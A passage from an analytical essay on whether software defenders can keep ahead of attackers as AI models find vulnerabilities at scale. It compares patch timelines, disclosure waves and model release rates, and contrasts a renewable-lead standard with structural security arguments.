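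| Company using well-staffed software | 30 days | 14 days | 43 days | 87 days | Too short | Enough |
| Hospital using volunteer-run software | 30 days | 180 days | 43 days | 253 days | Too short | Too short |

Mozilla was in the browser maker's position and shipped fixes for the 271 Firefox flaws in April, the month of the announcement. Many of the volunteer projects in the Project Glasswing backlog were more like the hospital's software.

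Even these totals are optimistic, because they describe typical flaws and machines, while attackers look for the ones patched last. Murphy and Stone cite a British survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks. A better measure would be the share of flaws that defenders have closed by the day the lead ends. By early November, maintainers had patched at best about 40 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22. If organizations fully installed 26 percent of those patches, the share that Verizon found for flaws under attack in 2025, they would have closed only about one flaw in ten.

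The lead can also fail when new models arrive faster than defenders can repair what each one finds. Suppose each model comes with a five-month lead, and repairing what it finds takes four months. The lead is long enough for one model, but if a new model arrives every three months and the same staff do the repairs in order, they finish the first job a month early, the second exactly on time and the third a month late, with each job after that falling another month behind.

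OpenAI released models even faster than that in 2026. In August, between its July and October searches of Linux, it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that this model found over 400 privilege escalation flaws in an unnamed "popular operating system kernel".

People called a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in late October "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialize. Emergency responders were strained, but to Lambert this looked like "the system working", with more people brought in to patch the internet. Lambert expects the number of vulnerabilities to level off, but only after a long time. Disclosures aren't successful attacks, and many of them lead to repairs. Still, defenders were plainly not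 finished patching when the period in Anthropic's shortest estimate ended.

### Two standards for lasting security

OpenAI relies on defenders renewing their lead with each new model. Its August announcement offers vetted defenders two levels of access, so that they can prepare "before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale". GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95 percent of a set of advanced hacking requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 2 percent, even for vetted users. AISI also treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, though it calls that time short.

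This standard is demanding because the renewal has to work every time. If each renewal has a 95 percent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that 20 in a row succeed is 36 percent. If an important new model appears every two months, 20 renewals take a little over three years. Success also requires that developers keep holding models back, that nobody steals one, and that no government builds an equal one in secret, all of which are outside defenders' control.

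Mozilla relies on a structural reason, meaning a feature of the system that leaves stronger attackers with little to gain. For Firefox, that feature is the finite supply of understandable defects. Cryptographers have a structural reason to discount faster computers, seL4's developers have one to rule out whole classes of flaw, and Buterin has one to expect air filters to keep working, because they clean the air whatever pathogen is in it. Nobody has to renew these reasons, but they can be mistaken, and then the defense may fail everywhere at once, as it did for SIKE.

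Anthropic uses both standards. It presents early access as an advantage for the most important defenders during a risky interim period. It expects that after this period developers will catch bugs before releasing their software, which would be a structural change.

Each claim should come with evidence that would make its supporters withdraw it.

| Claim | Evidence that should end it |
|---|---|
| Defenders can renew their lead with each model | Attackers get a comparable model before defenders have closed an agreed share of the flaws, or the backlog grows over several releases |
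| A mature program is running out of flaws | A stronger model finds many serious flaws in old code that defenders had already searched thoroughly |
| People can understand every flaw in the program | Models find serious flaws that experts can't follow, or AI-written code becomes too complex to review |
| A proof or security margin will hold | An attack works on real systems despite the proof, or a new method removes most of the margin |

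Volunteer-run open-source software has already failed to meet the standard of a renewable lead. In November, anyone could download a model comparable to Mythos 5, and most of the flaws reported in May still had no known patch. Firefox did much better, at least with the flaws from April.

Mozilla's structural claim is harder to judge because Mozilla never said what would count against it. It took the jump from 22 to 271 flaws as good news, and it would presumably have taken a fall as good news too. A claim that either result would support is close to the kind Herley complains about. Mozilla could fix this by agreeing in advance to drop the claim if, for instance, a new model in 2027 finds more than 20 high-severity flaws in code that hasn't changed since Firefox 159.
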